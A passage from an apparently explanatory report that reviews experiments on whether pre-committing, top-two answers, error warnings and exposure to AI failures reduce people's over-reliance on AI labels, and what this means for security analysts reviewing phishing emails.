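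Requiring analysts to judge every email themselves before considering the label would also take more time. They would presumably need at least as long as the unaided analysts in the trial, who took about 13% longer than the aided ones. An organisation could limit the extra time by requiring a first answer only for a random sample, for emails where a mistake would be especially harmful, or from the second reviewer in a two-person check.

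### Showing two answers instead of one

Xu and colleagues instead showed people the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. They tested this only on the questions where the model was least confident, taken from several areas including science, long documents and deception detection. The participants were laypeople recruited online.

| 122 test questions | Change in people's accuracy with two answers shown | p-value |
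|---|---|---|
| AI right (about 46) | +17.4 points | 0.006 |
| AI wrong (about 76) | +5.3 points | 0.213 |
| All | +9.9 points (from 28.4% to 38.3%) | |

The gain is about eight more right answers among the 46 questions and four among the 76. Xu and colleagues take the difference between the two groups as evidence of over-reliance. It doesn't meet the strict definition used here, because on average people did no worse on the questions the AI got wrong than they had unaided. The average may still hide some people who abandoned right answers. The researchers observed that wrong suggestions could distract people from careful reasoning, and that people tended to stick with the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

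The experiment also can't show that two answers are better than one, because no group saw a single answer. Without help, people had answered only 28.4% of these questions correctly, so one suggestion might have improved their results just as much.

For the simplest security decisions, where the only choices are "malicious" and "harmless", top-two advice gives an analyst no more information than the original label, unless it explains both answers. Two explanations would be useful because the analyst would see the best argument for each class instead of a case for just one. For a document reviewer choosing among several levels and categories of secret, the second answer itself could be useful too.

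Xu and colleagues also had the model split questions into smaller ones and send the ones it was unsure about to people. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts but did not improve it on questions about deception. For the deception questions, the model divided the conversations by topic, such as gardening advice, and none of the smaller questions was about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. A triage tool that divides an email into routine checks could fail in the same way if no check covers the attacker's trick.

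### Warnings about AI error

A warning is the easiest remedy to add, but the evidence on it is mixed. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments with an invented medical task. Participants classified tissue samples as healthy or diseased by judging whether most cells were dark or light. A simulated AI labelled 60 samples and was wrong on ten, always those with one particular mixture of cells. Participants then classified more samples without the AI, which showed whether they had picked up its mistake.

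| Experiment | What people read or received | Errors where the AI was wrong | Errors on the same mixture after the AI was switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | "20% of the recommendations are wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | "80% of the recommendations are correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2 (198 people online) | A general warning of errors and bias | about 17% | about 14% |
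| 2 | No warning | about 30% | about 28% |
| 3 (243 people online) | The same general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | The warning, but no AI advice at any point | 4% | 6% |

In the first experiment, the warning did not measurably worsen decisions on samples that the AI labelled correctly. Vicente and Matute conclude that it is better to emphasise the risk of error than accuracy. The difference between the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups was in that direction, but it was not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance.

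The general warning reduced errors in the second experiment, but in the third the same wording reduced them by only three percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Averaged over both experiments, the warning prevented errors on about eight of every 100 wrong labels. In the third experiment, people working without the AI made errors on only 4% of the samples. The AI's wrong labels added 31 percentage points to that error rate without a warning and 28 with one.

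Vicente and Matute also argue from the third experiment that warnings stop people from carrying the AI's mistakes into later work. After the AI was gone, the unwarned group made significantly more errors than the unaided group, while the warned group did not. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so this experiment is weaker evidence for the claim than the second one.

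*Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) tested a stronger instruction, which told people to stay sceptical and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. A comparison group received a more neutral message, which also mentioned that the AI could make errors. The 131 participants either classified geometric shapes or judged whether images were photographs or AI-generated fakes, first alone and in a later session with simulated advice.

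Wrong advice lowered d-prime by 0.64 in the group told to be sceptical and by 0.68 in the neutral group, which is no clear difference. Correct advice raised it by about 1.4 in the sceptical group and 1.5 in the neutral group, and this small difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The instruction to be sceptical therefore made people benefit slightly less from correct advice, without demonstrably protecting them from wrong advice. Because both groups knew that the AI could err, the experiment can't show whether a warning is better than none, but it suggests that a more insistent warning adds little.

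All the aided analysts in the phishing trial also had an accuracy notice, so its effect is unknown. Instead of telling analysts that 95% of "harmless" labels are right, an organisation could try telling them that one in 20 is wrong, which would cost nothing.

### Letting people see the AI fail

People might take an error more seriously if they see it happen. In some earlier experiments that Vicente and Matute review, people who saw an AI fail at the start followed its advice less afterwards. The review also warns that a bad first impression can cause under-reliance by making people too reluctant to use the AI.

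Seeing the AI make errors did not improve people's later decisions in the experiment by Peters and Scharlau. The simulated AI was right about 90% of the time at first, got worse until it was right only about 45% of the time, and then recovered. The researchers expected people to do better after the bad spell than before it, having learned to reject wrong advice. D-prime fell from about 2.0 to about 1.3 or 1.4 during the spell and only returned to 2.0 afterwards.

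The timing of an AI's error may matter as much as whether the error happens. *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) describes an online experiment in which 364 laypeople imagined that they were military operators or social media moderators. They looked at 14 images labeled by an AI. Most groups saw one false alarm, either serious or minor, at the beginning, at the end or at a random point. The other groups saw no errors.

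In the military version, a serious false alarm on the last image lowered trust by about 0.85 on a five-point scale compared with seeing no error, and lowered it more than a minor false alarm in the same place did. None of the comparisons in the social media version was significant. Freel and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this effect by arranging outputs to end on a success. A security team watching a supplier's demonstration should look at the full list of results, because a run of correct labels at the end may leave too good an impression.

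But participants in this experiment only rated their trust and did not make decisions with the AI's help. Lower trust may not change what people decide. In the spam study, Stites and colleagues found that people who trusted the model less were slower but no less likely to accept its verdicts. Freel and colleagues also showed participants false alarms but no missed threats. Training based on their results might teach staff to doubt "threat" labels, although wrong "harmless" labels caused most of the harm in the phishing trial.

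### Applying the results to security staff

Only two of these remedies, the feature lists for spam and the false alarms in military images, were tested on tasks with a security theme, both times on laypeople. The results on plants, tissue samples, shapes and general questions show how people may respond to a kind of advice, but applying them to analysts who review phishing reports or officers who screen baggage is extrapolation.

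Deciding before seeing the AI's advice may suit trained staff better than novices, because it works by giving people an answer of their own to defend. Professional phishing analysts caught 83% of the attacks unaided, so they would usually have recorded the right answer before seeing a wrong "harmless" label. The laypeople who saw top-two answers were right on 28.4% of the questions unaided, so they would have had a right answer to defend much less often. Warnings may be less effective at work than in an experiment. Participants in the tissue experiments read the warning once, shortly before a task of about 15 minutes, whereas an analyst might see the same notice every day for a year and stop noticing it.

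A warning can also lower accuracy on correct labels, which matters more as the classifier improves because correct labels then greatly outnumber wrong ones. If 95% of labels are right, a warning that raises accuracy on the wrong labels by eight points lowers total accuracy if it reduces accuracy on the correct ones by more than about 0.4 points (8 × 5 ÷ 95). If a missed attack counts 14 times as much as a false alarm, the warning can reduce accuracy on correct "harmless" labels by almost six points and still be worthwhile. Vicente and Matute had at most 100 people in each group, far too few to rule out a loss of 0.4 points. A security team that introduces a warning would need to track both false alarms and misses to find out whether the warning helps.
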